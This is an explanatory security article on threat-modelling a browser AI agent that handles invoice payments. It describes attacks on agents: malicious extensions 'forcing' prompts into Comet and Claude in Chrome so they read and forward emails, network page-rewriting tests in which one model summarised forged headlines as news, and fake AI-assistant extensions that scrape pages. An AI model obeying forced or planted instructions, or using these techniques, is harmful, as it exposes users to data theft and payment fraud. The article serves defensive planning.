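In Chrome, the extension could also switch on the camera and microphone. The attacker did this by using privileges that Google had given to the AI feature, without steering the agent.

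For the invoice task, control of the agent matters more. Clubic's *Des chercheurs ont réussi à détourner les fonctions IA de Chrome, Edge* reports that Comet accepted commands from several Perplexity addresses, including a test domain less protected than the main site. Forever Security demonstrated this by having Comet read the five latest emails in a test account, summarise them and send the summary to another address. Claude in Chrome had a similar weakness, in that a trusted marketing page could pass prompts to the agent's side panel, according to Ankura (2026), a consultancy's security bulletin.

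Forever Security calls the technique "prompt forcing". Unlike an injected instruction, a forced prompt arrives through the same channel as the user's own requests, so a safeguard that looks for instructions in untrusted content doesn't examine it. Masking the page wouldn't help either, because designs that use masking trust the user's request.

These were demonstrations, and the extension had to be running in the victim's browser already. The findings on Comet, Opera Neon and Claude come from Forever Security's own account. Google fixed the Chrome flaw in January 2026, and Microsoft fixed the Edge flaw in July. Ankura reports that all the vendors have patched their products.

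A malicious extension doesn't need an agent to steal a payment. In June 2026, The Hacker News reported an active campaign in which a fake "Google Notes" extension replaced cryptocurrency wallet addresses when users began a transaction. An agent makes such attacks easier because the attacker can ask for a task in a sentence instead of writing code for each website. In some products, the agent also gives the attacker access to files that an ordinary extension can't read.

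Moving the agent to a remote browser keeps it away from the employee's extensions, but the employee still types the request into a local browser. Gispan's *Top 5 GenAI Tools Vulnerable to Man-in-the-Prompt Attack, Billions Could Be Affected* describes an extension with no special permissions that could insert prompts into ChatGPT and read the replies. The tests were on the chat page, but the same access would presumably let an extension alter a request meant for a remote agent. Gispan's employer, LayerX, found that 53% of enterprise users had more than ten extensions. As a browser security company, LayerX had a commercial interest in the problem, but a company can easily count the extensions in its own employees' browsers.

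The most direct control is to run the agent in a separate browser profile with no other extensions installed. The employee should type requests in a similarly clean profile.

### An attacker on the network

A network attacker sits between the agent and a website and rewrites pages before they reach the agent. *Framework for Real-World OpenClaw Security Evaluation* (Zhao and Cui, 2026) presents ClawTrap, a tool for testing OpenClaw agents against this attack. ClawTrap can replace a whole page, add a pop-up to a genuine page, or change individual details such as a price. Zhao and Cui demonstrated the first two.

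In one test, agents were asked what was on bbc.com and given a forged page. GPT-5-mini summarised the invented headlines as news. GPT-5.4 flagged that the page wasn't the normal BBC homepage, tentatively attributed the change to something on the network rewriting it, and suggested checking the BBC's news feed. In the other test, a fake warning covered part of Google's homepage. GPT-5.4, GLM-5 and Qwen3.5 identified the warning as fake, while GPT-5-nano mostly listed the page's elements and didn't flag anything as suspicious.

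Zhao and Cui conclude that stronger models are better at detecting tampering, but two demonstrations without success rates are weak evidence, and all these models are now old. It also isn't clear that GPT-5-nano did badly, since nothing suggests that it obeyed the fake warning. The larger problem is that a model can check the BBC's homepage against a rough expectation of how it looks, but has no such expectation for a supplier's account number. Changing one number on a genuine page is the third kind of attack, which Zhao and Cui did not demonstrate.

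Most websites encrypt their traffic with HTTPS, which normally prevents anyone on the network from altering it. ClawTrap depends on scripts installed on the agent's own machine that send its traffic through the researchers' proxy, so the simulated attacker has far more access than the owner of a hostile Wi-Fi network would. A company can create similar access if it decrypts staff traffic to inspect it. Whoever runs the inspection proxy can then read the invoice and alter the payment page, and therefore belongs in the threat model.

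### The add-on supplier and the user

An add-on gives the agent new tools or instructions and goes wherever the agent goes, including into a virtual machine that the employee's browser extensions can't reach. An attacker can also supply the whole assistant. Zargarov's *AiFrame* describes 30 Chrome extensions that posed as AI assistants for summarising, chatting and writing, and affected more than 260,000 users. The extensions shared code and servers.

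Those servers could command the extension that Zargarov examined to extract the text of the page the user was viewing, even if the page was behind a login. The extension's interface loaded from a remote site, so its operators could change what it did after the Chrome Web Store had reviewed it. Several of the 30 extensions carried the store's "Featured" label. Approving an add-on once is therefore a weak control when its supplier can change it later without a new review.

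The user can get the agent to do more than any other party can, because most defences judge everything else against the user's request. A dishonest employee could tell the agent to pay a friend's account, approve the payment and then blame a forged invoice. An older accounting control would prevent this by requiring a second person to release any payment to a new account, whether a person or the agent entered it. Better defences against injection wouldn't help, because the instruction comes from the user.

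### The invoice task in three deployments

The next table applies the procedure to the three places where the agent can run. It assumes that the employee has signed in to both sites and that the accounting site can enforce a payment limit.

| Deployment | Asset | Entry point | Boundary crossed | Control | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote browser | Payment | Forged invoice | User and agent authority | Payment limit on the accounting site | Losses within the limit |
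| Remote browser | Mailbox | Planted text in an email | Instruction and data | A separate mailbox for invoices | Leaked invoices |
| Remote browser | Local files | Files the employee uploads | Machine and outside | Upload only what the task needs | Leak of the uploaded files |
| Employee's browser | Payment | Forged invoice or malicious extension | User and agent authority | The same payment limit | Losses within the limit |
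| Employee's browser | Other signed-in accounts | Planted text or malicious extension | User and agent authority | A separate profile with two sign-ins | Accounts that the mailbox can reset |
| Employee's browser | Local files | A flaw in the agent's browser components | Machine and outside | Fast updates and no file permission | Flaws that nobody has fixed |
| Whole desktop | Payment | Forged invoice, or a window that catches the click | User and agent authority; screen and action | The same payment limit | Losses within the limit |
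| Whole desktop | Local files | Planted text in any open program | Machine and outside | A separate machine for the agent | Files copied to that machine |

Moving the agent from the employee's desktop to a remote browser greatly reduces the risk to local files but leaves the payment as exposed as before. On the desktop, planted text could lead the agent to any document that an approved program can open. In the remote browser, the agent can reach only the local files that the employee uploads.

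A payment limit works in all three deployments because the accounting site checks each request on its own server, wherever the click came from. Suppose the rule allows payments only to registered suppliers, up to a daily total, and anything else needs approval on the employee's phone. A payment to a new account number on a forged invoice would then need approval because the account isn't registered to a supplier.

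The daily total covers cases where the supplier list itself is wrong. If the limit is $L$ a day and someone reconciles the accounts every $d$ days, the most the company can lose before anyone looks is

$$\text{Loss}_{\max} = L \times d$$

With a limit of $2,000 a day on total payments and a check every five days, the maximum loss is $10,000. A limit on each payment wouldn't cap the loss, because an attacker could split a large invoice into several small ones.

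The limit also holds against the stronger attackers. An extension or a network attacker can change what the browser displays and sends, but neither can change a limit stored on the accounting site's server unless the signed-in account has permission to edit it. Someone other than the employee should therefore control the limit. The site should also send the approval request to the phone, since the browser's version may be false.

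The limit also interrupts legitimate work, because a $6,000 invoice always needs the employee's approval. It applies to the employee's own payments too, unless the agent has a separate account. Some accounting sites may offer neither limits nor separate accounts. The company could then let the agent prepare payments in a file that a person uploads, though this would save less time.

### Changes that should reopen the model

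Chen and colleagues distinguish where a failure becomes visible from where someone created the conditions for it. A wrong payment in June may result from a permission an administrator granted in March. The company therefore needs to revisit the threat model when the deployment changes, without waiting for an incident.

A new connector changes how data reaches the agent. In a product like Cowork, which uses connectors instead of the screen when it can, connecting the accounting software could bypass every control that monitors clicks, though it would also remove the risk of a misplaced click. The company should then redraw the data flows and choose the controls again.

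Signing the agent in to a new account can expose more than that account's contents. If the employee uses a main work mailbox instead of one that receives only invoices, the list of assets must also include every service that sends login codes to that main mailbox.

Turning on memory gives the agent an input that persists between tasks. The company has to decide whether the agent may save bank details. The simplest answer is no, since the accounting site already stores them.

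Browser extensions can change while keeping the same name. *From a Sophisticated Browser-Extension Supply-Chain Compromise to a VibeCoded Twist* (monxresearch-sec, 2026) describes ShotBird, a legitimate Chrome extension with the "Featured" label that became a channel for malware after an apparent change of owner. A list of approved names would not have revealed this change, so the company should also record each extension's owner, version and permissions.

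A model update can make the agent harder to fool but also better at completing an attack once fooled, as happened between some versions of Claude in Liao and colleagues' tests. The company can keep a set of forged and genuine invoices and run the agent on them in a test account after each update. Testing with 50 forgeries can reveal a sudden decline, but even if the agent rejects all 50, it may still fail occasionally. The payment limit should stay in place whatever the result.
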